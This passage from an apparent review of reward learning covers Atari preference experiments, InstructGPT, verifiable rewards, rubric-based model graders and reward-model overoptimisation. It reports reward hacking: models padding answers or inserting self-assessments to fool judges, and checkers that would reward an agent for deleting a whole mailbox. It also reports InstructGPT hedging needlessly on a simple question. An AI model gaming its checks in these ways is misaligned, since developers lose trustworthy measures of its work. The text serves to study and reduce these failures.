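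The researchers also tested the reward model directly. When they swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger reward model scored the correct version higher 97% of the time. It was less reliable when labellers improved a summary by shortening it, scoring the improved version higher only 63% of the time, while people preferred that version 76% of the time. Training too hard against an earlier reward model eventually made the summaries worse, as with the frozen reward models in Atari.

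ROUGE, the usual automatic measure, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with one written by a person. It agreed with labellers on 57% of pairs of summaries from models trained to imitate people, but on only about 50% of pairs from a model trained on human feedback, which is no better than chance. A hidden-score test using ROUGE would therefore have stopped being informative once the summaries became good.

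Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to spend as much labour on high-quality demonstrations as on feedback, so they did not test imitation with equally careful data. Part of the gain over imitation may therefore come from the care they took with the data rather than from learning a reward.

### Following customers' instructions

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) moved from a single task to the varied requests of OpenAI's customers. They started from GPT-3, which had up to 175 billion adjustable numbers, and called the result InstructGPT. Most of the prompts, the texts that tell the model what to do, came from customers trying earlier versions on a test page, and labellers wrote the rest.

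About 40 contractors did the labelling. They wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate those answers. For another 33,000 prompts, they ranked between four and nine of the model's answers. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons, so each prompt yielded between 6 and 36. The researchers trained the reward model on these comparisons with the usual loss, then trained the language model on the reward model's predictions with the penalty for drifting. Because this made the language model worse at some standard language tests, they also mixed in more of the original pretraining.

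Labellers graded the models on prompts from customers whose requests had not appeared in training. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% when GPT-3 was given a carefully written introduction showing what was wanted. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3, which is over 100 times larger.

Reward learning explains only part of the 85% result, which also includes the gain from imitating the labellers' answers. The full-sized model trained only to imitate those answers is a better baseline, and InstructGPT beat it 73% of the time.

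To test whether InstructGPT had learned only the preferences of the labellers who trained it, the researchers hired a second group who had produced no training data. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first. In another test, reward models predicted the choices of labellers they had learned from with 72% accuracy and the choices of a group they had never seen with 70%. Both figures are close to the 73% rate at which two labellers agreed with each other. Both groups of labellers came from the same suppliers, so they could still share blind spots.

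Other measures depend less on taste. On tasks that required using only the information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But InstructGPT also hedged on simple questions. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately, then listed the pumpkin being obliterated as one possible outcome. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that such hedging came from their instructions to labellers to reward humility about what one knows.

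The contractors who labelled the Atari game Pong knew the goal, but Ouyang and colleagues' labellers had to infer what an unknown customer meant from the prompt alone, and could not see where the answer would be used. The researchers also had labellers put helpfulness first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. They claim only that the method can fit a model to a specific group of people for a specific use. The group here consisted of mostly English-speaking contractors in the United States and Southeast Asia, following OpenAI's instructions.

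### Why researchers turned to language

Ziegler and colleagues published in September 2019, nearly two years before the BASALT proposal, so the argument that Atari makes a poor benchmark cannot have started this work. In that proposal, Shah and colleagues cite the summarisation study as an existing success on a fuzzy task. Dissatisfaction with simple environments did play a part. Ziegler and colleagues wanted to train systems on tasks "defined only by human judgment" and noted that researchers had so far applied deep reward learning only to fairly simple simulations. Christiano and colleagues had stated the same aim in 2017, and BASALT also grew out of it.

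Ziegler and colleagues also chose language because people usually express complicated values in words, and because a dialogue has no obvious goal apart from what the person taking part wants. Automatic measures such as ROUGE were also known to reward bad text when a system trained on them. Another reason was longer-term safety research. In proposals such as debate, AI systems help people judge work that is too hard to judge alone, and the systems have to explain themselves in language to do it. Cotra made a related case for language models in 2021.

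Human feedback would have helped little if the language models had been unable to write. Under the formula for the optimal policy, feedback can only make a model's existing answers more or less likely. GPT-2 could already produce a cheerful sentence some of the time, and 5,000 human choices were enough to make it do so reliably. Minecraft had no comparable model to start from until OpenAI's VPT in 2022, and VPT's agents still could not build a house. In 2023, Milani and colleagues observed that researchers had still applied few methods for learning from human feedback to large pretrained models outside language.

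Commercial demand explains the third study much better than the first. The first, by Ziegler and colleagues, used books, Reddit posts and news, whereas the third, by Ouyang and colleagues, began by discussing models already used in hundreds of applications. About 57% of customers' prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% asked for text classification or answers to questions, the tasks that automatic measures handle best. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to versions of GPT-3 trained on two large collections of public language tasks, 78% of the time for one collection and 79% for the other. This finding resembles the criticism of benchmarks in BASALT, but it came from examining customers' prompts.

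The method also took far less computing than pretraining. The reinforcement learning stage for the largest InstructGPT model used 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. A company that had already trained GPT-3 could make it much more useful with little additional computing.

People still dispute how much the feedback mattered commercially. In comments on the forum post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one participant argues that John Schulman, whose team they believe built ChatGPT, turned to language models because of GPT-3's success and would have done so without RLHF. Commenters also disagree over whether imitation works nearly as well as RLHF or RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. The measured results fall between these two opinions. InstructGPT's 73% win rate over imitation is a substantial gain, but imitation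 had already improved considerably on GPT-3.

In the most plausible account, researchers looked beyond games because they wanted to handle goals without a programmatic reward, pretrained models made language the domain where this worked, and customers gave companies a reason to pay for it. Criticism of Atari as a test came later, when the change was already under way.

### Rewards that code can check

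Some language-model training has since returned to programmatic rewards. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), code checks each answer, and the result is the reward. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists suitable subjects: mathematics, where software can confirm a result; programming, where the code can be run against tests; formal logic; factual questions with an answer in a database; and games that someone wins or loses, which would include Pong.

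*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* cites as a prominent example group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its 2025 model DeepSeek-R1. The reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so the difficulty is in finding any correct answers rather than in interpreting noisy preferences. GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same question. If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and the group has 16 answers, all 16 will fail about 98% of the time, and the model will learn nothing from their equal rewards. Agents in Montezuma's Revenge had the same trouble finding rewards, and a competent starting point helps in both cases.

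*The Hitchhiker's Guide* counts the absence of reward-model errors as the main advantage of verifiable rewards, because no network learns the reward from people. It allows one exception, an answer that passes the check without being right, but that exception can be large. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to practical problems in this kind of training, warns that a verifiable reward is "not the same as un-gameable". It rates the gap between check and goal as low for mathematics and software tests, but higher for search and some website tasks, where a model can satisfy a precise rule without doing what the rule was meant to measure.

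Tasks on a computer desktop show how such a gap arises. *UI-Mate* (2026) generates both the tasks and the programs that check them, because writing them by hand is expensive. Every checker $R$ must satisfy

$$R(\mathcal{E}_0) = 0, \qquad R(\mathcal{E}^*) = 1$$

where $\mathcal{E}_0$ is the state of the computer at the start and $\mathcal{E}^*$ is an example of the finished task. Suppose the instruction is to delete one email. A checker that looks only for the absence of that email meets both conditions, and would also give full reward to an agent that emptied the mailbox. *UI-Mate* therefore adds a second stage that tests whether each checker really captures its instruction.

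Training can make a faulty check do active harm. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when the reward rises while correctness falls. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model gives a correct answer 10% of the time, a wrong answer that the checker accepts 60% of the time, and a wrong answer that it rejects 30% of the time. The average reward is 0.7. In the simplest form of this training, each kind of answer gets a push equal to its probability times the difference between its reward and the average:

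| Answer | Probability | Reward | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.1 | 1 | +0.03 |
| Wrong but accepted | 0.6 | 1 | +0.18 |
| Wrong and rejected | 0.3 | 0 | −0.21 |

Because the probabilities must add up to 1, an answer becomes more common only if its push exceeds the probability-weighted average of 0.048. Correct answers get a push of 0.03, so they become rarer even though the checker gives them all full reward. The accepted errors become more common because the model already makes them so often.

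A developer who sees only the rewards would see steady improvement. Moya and colleagues prove that the information available in ordinary training is in general not enough to detect such errors, or to guarantee reducing them without also losing correct answers. They propose auditing some of the answers for correctness and using the results to correct the training. In their experiments, including one with a language model, partial audits reduced the accepted errors and increased correctness.

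### Rubrics and model graders

Code cannot check whether medical advice is clear or an essay is persuasive. For such tasks, developers increasingly use another language model as the judge. In the simplest version, the model chooses between two options, as the human labellers did for Atari. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) includes a prompt in which a model sees a conversation with two possible replies and must answer only "A" or "B", depending on which reply is better by one named principle, regardless of its other merits.

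A rubric gives the judge more guidance by listing criteria for a particular prompt, and the reward depends on how many of them the judge finds satisfied. A rubric for a medical question might include naming the likely cause and saying when to see a doctor. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the idea to Constitutional AI, an earlier method that used one fixed set of principles for every task. By 2026, according to *Rubric Dropout* (2026), rubrics had become a standard way to train language models on tasks without checkable answers.

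The judge's errors then become part of the reward. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the judge's score $J$ for an answer as

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real quality, $B$ is the combined effect of the judge's biases and $\epsilon$ is random noise. The biases include a liking for long answers, for flattery and for answers that vouch for their own quality. Suppose a concise answer is worth 0.7 and a padded one 0.6, but padding adds 0.2 to the judge's score. Judging the two answers a hundred times would average out the noise and still favour the padded one, 0.8 to 0.7. The busy-paddle judge in Pong would cause the same kind of error, but a language model has many more ways to find out what its judge likes.

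*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* cites work in which models fooled the graders during training by including long assessments of their own answers, so the researchers added criteria against this. The rubric can also be at fault. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes cases in which a poor answer earned full reward because it met all the criteria a language model had written.

*Rubric Dropout* used two judges to measure the problem. It trained models on medical and scientific rubrics with one language model as the judge, then had a stronger model grade their answers to questions from outside the training set. The models learned to satisfy the training judge without writing better answers. Leaving out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step reduced the problem, presumably because a trick that satisfies one criterion is no longer rewarded every time. The stronger judge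 is also a language model, however, so this comparison would miss any bias that both judges share.

Rubrics have made fuzzy tasks easier to train on, but someone still has to decide whether the criteria add up to a good answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* similarly treats verifiable rewards as a complement to human feedback, because they usually capture only a narrow part of quality. A rubric for the waterfall photograph could list falling water, a clear view and good light, and a language model could probably check all three. But people would still have to judge whether the picture was scenic, at least until someone had shown that the model's judgments matched theirs on pictures optimized to score well with the model.

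## What Atari still offers as a cheap, controlled testbed

A developer who trains a model on a rubric or a reward model rarely has a separate, trusted measure that shows when training has gone wrong. In an Atari experiment, the hidden score provides one, and reading it takes no extra work. Researchers can therefore run controlled experiments on what happens after a judge gives a label.

### Labels with a chosen error rate

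Researchers can get as many labels as they want from a synthetic oracle and set its error rate. Ibarz and colleagues used this to separate the contractors' mistakes from their different ideas of good play.

"Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Demonstrations in Atari" replaced its human contractors with an oracle that mislabelled a fixed share of the pairs. The goal and the rest of the method stayed the same, with demonstrations, 6,800 labels and no automatic labels, so any fall in score had to come from the mistakes or from chance. At the contractors' own error rate of 5% to 10%, scores fell little in most games but sharply in Montezuma's Revenge.

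A little algebra shows why most games tolerate such errors. Suppose a judge would prefer the first clip with probability $P$, and an error then reverses a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the judge's labels. The first clip now wins with probability

$$(1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon(1-P) = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1 - 2\varepsilon)\left(P - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

If the labels' random error rate $\varepsilon$ is below one half, the better clip is still preferred more often, so the errors weaken the evidence without reversing it. For a close pair, the number of labels needed to detect the preference grows by a factor of about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, which is 1.23 at a 5% error rate, 1.56 at 10% and 2.78 at 20%. Random errors should therefore do little harm in a game where the agent has more labels than it needs.

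If Pong and Breakout behaved like most of the other games, random mistakes alone are hard to accept as the reason for the low scores with the contractors' labels. Mistakes may have played some part in Pong, though, because extra human labels significantly improved the score there, whereas a few synthetic labels had been enough.

In Montezuma's Revenge, by contrast, most pairs of clips contain no points, so the correct label is a tie. Suppose only 2% of the 6,800 pairs (136) differ in score, and a judge who errs on a tied pair picks a clip at random. At a 10% error rate, the judge would give about 122 correct labels on the pairs that differ and 666 false preferences on the tied pairs. The false preferences should partly cancel out, but a network with so few correct preferences to learn from can easily fit the noise.

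Private Eye also has sparse rewards, but Ibarz and colleagues do not single it out as sensitive to label errors. Agents trained on the game in this set-up already did worse than imitation with perfect labels, so errors had little room to lower their scores.

An oracle that errs at random is still a crude model of a person. People are more likely to choose wrongly between two similar clips than between a crash and a clean lap. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, simulate this by adding noise to the underlying reward before the software works out its labels. If the noise in each clip's total follows a bell curve with standard deviation $s$, the oracle prefers the worse of two clips with probability

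$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2}\,s}\right)$$

where $\Delta$ is the true difference between their totals. This is 24% when $\Delta$ equals $s$, and under 2% when $\Delta$ is three times $s$. Researchers can test the same method under both kinds of error and see whether its ranking against other methods changes.

### Six kinds of feedback from one reward

A known reward can stand in for other kinds of human feedback too. Metz and colleagues generated six kinds from the play of partly and fully trained agents:

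- Ratings: the software divides the range of total rewards into ten equal bands and marks each clip from 1 to 10.
- Comparisons: the software prefers the clip with the higher total, and leaves out pairs that are nearly equal.
- Corrections: the software returns the simulator to the start of a clip, lets an expert agent play from there, and keeps the new version if it earns more.
- Demonstrations: the software shows the expert's play without the clip it improved on.
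- Descriptions: the software groups similar situations and actions, and gives each group its average reward.
- Descriptive preferences: the software says which of two such groups has the higher average.

Each of the ten tasks has five datasets of 10,000 clips or groups. The ratings alone come to 500,000, and at five seconds each, a person would need almost 700 hours to give them.

Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally produced the best agents, although demonstrations did better for a simulated swimming robot. This ranking probably depends heavily on the feedback being simulated. A simulated description supplies the average true reward of a whole group of situations, and nobody could supply that number for a task without a score. Because synthetic feedback can easily be more informative than anything a person could give, it is a poor guide to what kind of feedback to collect from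 people. Metz and colleagues encourage studies with people to find realistic levels of error for each kind of feedback.

### Repeated runs and failed ideas

Free labels also make it practical to repeat an experiment. If the scores of identical runs have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the difference between the average of $m$ runs of one method and $n$ runs of another has a standard error of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{m} + \frac{1}{n}}$$

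Ibarz and colleagues had the resources for only one run with human labels and three with synthetic labels, so the standard error of the difference between the two averages is 1.15$\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of scores across runs. The difference has to reach about 2.3$\sigma$, or two standard errors, before it can be distinguished from chance. With 20 synthetic-label runs per method, a difference of 0.63$\sigma$ between two methods is enough. The extra runs matter most in games like Breakout, where scores varied greatly from run to run depending on whether the agent discovered how to tunnel behind the wall.

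Atari also lets researchers test ideas that may fail. Ibarz and colleagues list seven that brought no overall improvement. For example, they let the reward model and the agent share part of their networks, since both have to learn to process the same screen images, but this made training unstable. They also collected labels on pairs in which both clips came from demonstrations, which made no difference. Gradually phasing out imitation helped in Enduro, where the demonstrator was poor, but testing on other games showed that it hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the agent depended on the demonstrations.

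The black patch that hid the score sat in a slightly different place in the demonstrations than in the agent's own play. Researchers discovered by accident that this difference alone reduced scores to zero in the games that relied most on demonstrations. On a task judged by eye, a team might have attributed the failure to the task's difficulty.

### Human time and computing time

Costs differ most in human judging. Judges took 273 hours to compare 3,049 pairs for *BEDD*, the BASALT dataset, or about 5.4 minutes per pair. The average ranged from 4.9 minutes for making a waterfall to 6.2 for building a house. Ibarz and colleagues assumed 750 labels an hour for Atari, or 4.8 seconds each, so a Minecraft comparison took nearly 70 times as long. It also produced more information, because the judges justified their choices in writing and answered several other questions.

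| Source of labels | Time per comparison | Time for 6,800 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| BASALT judges | 5.4 minutes | 609 hours |
| People judging Atari clips | 4.8 seconds | 9 hours |
| Synthetic oracle | No human time | No human time |

At the BASALT pace, the million or so labels that Ibarz and colleagues used across all their runs would have taken about 90,000 hours.

Computing is a real expense, however. In *CALE*, Farebrother and Castro (2024) trained Atari agents on P100 graphics chips, a 2016 model, and a run of 200 million frames took five to seven days. Each run by Ibarz and colleagues also used 200 million frames, as 50 million steps of four frames each. At the same speed, their 324 runs would occupy one chip for four to six years, or 100 chips for two to three weeks. This is a rough estimate, since the algorithms differ, a reward model adds work, and newer chips are faster.

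A shorter test called Atari 100k allows an agent only 100,000 actions in each of 26 games. Farebrother and Castro report that each run takes one to two hours, so five runs of every game would take one chip at most 11 days, which a small university group can manage. But the test is very short for learning from preferences as Ibarz and colleagues did it. They updated the reward model only every 100,000 steps, so an Atari 100k run would end just as the first update was due. Researchers would have to collect most of the labels before training or update the model far more often.

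### A reward model that plays the human

Research on language models had moved to tasks without a score, but researchers soon needed one to measure how far a model can optimise a learned reward before its answers get worse. They have to grade the model at many points in training, for many sizes of reward model, and human graders would be too slow and expensive. Gao and colleagues (2022) therefore recreated the hidden-score test for text in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

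"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" replaces the human labellers with a fixed "gold" reward model. The gold model labels pairs of answers, and a second reward model, the proxy, learns from those labels. The researchers then optimise the language model against the proxy alone and track how the gold model would have scored its answers. The gold model has the same role as the score in Pong, and the proxy has the role of the learned reward. Ziegler and colleagues had used a network trained on product reviews in a similar way in 2019, but mainly to check that their method worked.

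The researchers compared two ways of optimising. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-$n$ sampling, leaves the language model unchanged, draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They measured how far each had moved from the original model by

$$d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_{\text{init}})}$$

the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the optimised policy $\pi$ and the original $\pi_{\text{init}}$. For best-of-$n$ the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, provided no two answers tie. It is 1.8 for the best of 16 answers and 5.9 for the best of 1,000, so each further step away from the original takes many more samples.

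If $R$ is the gain in gold score over the original model, these formulas fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d)$$

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d)$$

In each formula, $\alpha$ describes how quickly the gold score improves at the start, and $\beta$ describes how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. The gold score rises and then falls, although the proxy score may still be climbing.

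For best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. With the illustrative values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when $d$ is 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and the gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

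The two coefficients changed smoothly, and roughly logarithmically, with the proxy's number of parameters, so the researchers could predict the gold score that a proxy of a given size would allow. Larger language models started from better answers and gained less from optimisation, but they peaked at about the same distance as smaller ones and showed a similar gap between proxy and gold scores.

Gao and colleagues also tested the penalty for drifting from the original model, which had become standard in training with human feedback. At any given distance from the original, the penalty allowed a higher proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score. In their experiments, then, stopping training earlier would have worked about as well. Researchers could not have learned this from the proxy score alone, because it made the penalty look useful.

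*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that researchers have since found the same rise and fall in methods that train a language model directly on preferences, with no separate reward model. It also notes that Gao and colleagues varied the number of preference labels but did not find an explicit law for its effect. A developer deciding how many labels to buy could use such a law to work out how far a given set of labels allows the model to be optimised.

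The gold model is a weaker reference than a game score because it is a neural network's estimate of what people like. Its preferences are probably also easier for another network to learn than a person's would be. The formulas therefore can't predict exactly where human approval of a real chatbot would peak. The general shape is better supported, because Stiennon and colleagues also saw quality fall when training went too far, with people judging the summaries. Frozen reward models had failed in a similar way in three Atari games.

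### Where researchers test preference learning now

Four papers from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the case against known scores has not persuaded everyone to test preference-learning methods mainly on tasks that only people can grade. All four use simulators with programmatic rewards, though none uses Atari.

Metz and colleagues chose six simulated bodies that walk, run or swim, one robot-arm task and three driving tasks. *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used only Meta-World, a collection of robot-arm tasks. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) mainly used the DeepMind Control Suite, where simulated bodies move or navigate. *PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combined tasks from Meta-World and the Control Suite with two from Robosuite, another robot simulator.

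| Paper | Source of the labels | How the researchers graded the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Metz and colleagues | Simulated from the true reward | Total true reward |
| Nabail and colleagues | Simulated from the true reward | Success at programmed tasks |
| Yang and colleagues | Simulated from the true reward for 16 tasks, human for three datasets | Total true reward or success rate |
| Wang and colleagues | Human, 100 labels for each practice task | Total true reward or success rate |

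Four papers are too few to show what share of the field works this way, and *OPRIDE*, also from 2026, did have people compare clips of Atari games. Still, the four use quite different methods, and all use a reward that somebody had already programmed.

Nabail and colleagues show how such a testbed is useful. Their agent learns a model of its environment and plans with it, favouring actions whose outcomes are promising or uncertain. It also chooses which pairs to have labelled, ranking candidates from all its recorded play by predicted reward and by how much its reward models disagree. On average, it needed less experience than rival methods to learn the tasks. A fair comparison of ways to choose pairs must give each method the same number of labels from an equally reliable judge, and a program can guarantee both.

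Yang and colleagues trained a reward model on comparisons and plotted its rewards against the true ones. The learned values bunched together in the middle of the range, so the best and worst moments received rewards that were too similar. Their own method doesn't use a reward model. It first learns from unlabelled recordings how an agent's actions lead from one situation to another, and then uses preferences to find the behaviour people want. Reducing the labels from 2,000 pairs to 200 lowered its performance by only about 10%, and it still outperformed the competing methods when 20% of the labels were wrong.

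The method's lead was less consistent when people supplied the labels. On four tasks with a simulated walking figure, it averaged 763 points with synthetic labels, while the best earlier preference-based method averaged 254. On the three datasets labelled by people, it scored 70 to a competing method's 76 on the first, 89 to 75 on the second, and 71 to 70 on the third. The tasks differed, and only two of the competing methods could use a fixed set of human labels, so these results don't cleanly compare human labels with synthetic ones. They are still a good reason to include human labels in the main results as well.

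Wang and colleagues collected human labels on practice tasks and used them to predict preferences on a new task without any feedback on it. They argue that this can work because people have preferences that carry over between tasks, such as a liking for efficient movement and steady handling of objects. They measured the accuracy of their predictions by comparing them with the choices of a program that follows the true reward. That program favors steady handling only if somebody wrote it into the reward, so a prediction that correctly matched people's preferences could be counted as a mistake.

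### Why robots replaced Atari

Researchers changed simulators partly for technical reasons. Farebrother and Castro point out that the Arcade Learning Environment accepts only 18 separate joystick actions, whereas many learning algorithms produce continuous outputs, such as the force to apply at a joint. Their developers have mostly tested these algorithms on simulated robots. Wang and colleagues' method, for example, builds on soft actor-critic, which in its usual form cannot choose from a list of 18 actions.

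*CALE* removes this obstacle by letting the agent set the joystick's angle and how far to push it. Researchers can now test the same algorithm on robots and Atari games. In the first results, though, soft actor-critic did much worse overall than DQN, an older algorithm designed for Atari, probably because nobody had tuned soft actor-critic for the games.

Atari would test how a method handles ties between clips, which are rarer in the simulated robot tasks. Farebrother and Castro compared the rewards that exploring agents receive and found that a larger share of them are zero in Atari than in most of the DeepMind Control Suite. An oracle can find a difference between nearly any two clips when the reward changes at almost every step, but it has to call many of them equal when points are rare. Such ties ruined learning in Montezuma's Revenge, and a method tested only on simulated robots will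 have encountered few of them.

The choice of robot task also matters. Metz and colleagues include the standard Hopper, on which an agent with a constant reward and no goal information scores about 1,000. Yang and colleagues avoided a popular set of recorded robot data because of the "survival instinct", a tendency of agents trained on such recordings to do well even when their rewards are wrong. A study that uses either kind of task without an uninformed baseline risks crediting the labels for performance that came from the environment.

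### Atari in ordinary reinforcement learning

Researchers still use Atari to study agents that do see the score. Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, report the best results so far on ten of the hardest games, among agents that learn from a single stream of play. Their agent, Wayfarer, learns skills that last for many steps, such as crossing a room or climbing down a ladder. It finds these skills without using the score, by learning which parts of the game are hard to reach from one another. It then uses the score to decide when each skill is worth using.

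The largest gains came in games such as Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where agents trained on preferences alone had made no progress. Skills like Wayfarer's might take an agent to places where it can score before it has received any labels, and so partly replace the demonstrations that Ibarz and colleagues used. Lintunen and Machado did not test this with human feedback. Such a test would also need a stronger uninformed baseline, because an agent that explores this well may score points without being told the goal.

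The games are simple enough for precise experiments on what a network has learned. Beylier and colleagues could mark exactly which pixels belonged to the ball, a paddle or a brick. They measured how much agents relied on each object, using the same 50 screens throughout training so that any shift had to come from the network. They also built their own version of Pong so they could change the reward without changing the rest of the game. The same approach could show which objects a reward model depends on, and whether that changes as more labels arrive.

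### Questions for Atari and questions for people

| Question | Can Atari answer it? | How, or why not |
|---|---|---|
| How many wrong labels can a method tolerate? | Yes | Researchers set the oracle's error rate and compare scores. Errors made by people may follow a different pattern. |
| Which pairs of clips should a judge see? | Yes | Each way of choosing pairs gets the same number of labels from the same oracle. |
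| When does further training on a learned reward do harm? | Yes | Researchers plot the learned reward and the hidden score side by side. |
| How much do the labels contribute? | Yes, with an uninformed baseline | The baseline shows what an agent can score from the game's own clues. |
| Do people's labels match a written goal? | Partly | The score reveals a mismatch but not whether the judge made a mistake or wanted something else. |
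| Can people convey a goal that nobody has formalised? | No | Somebody has to formalise the goal before code can compute a score for it. |
| Can people judge long, open-ended work reliably? | No | Atari judges compare clips of under two seconds, with a known right answer. |
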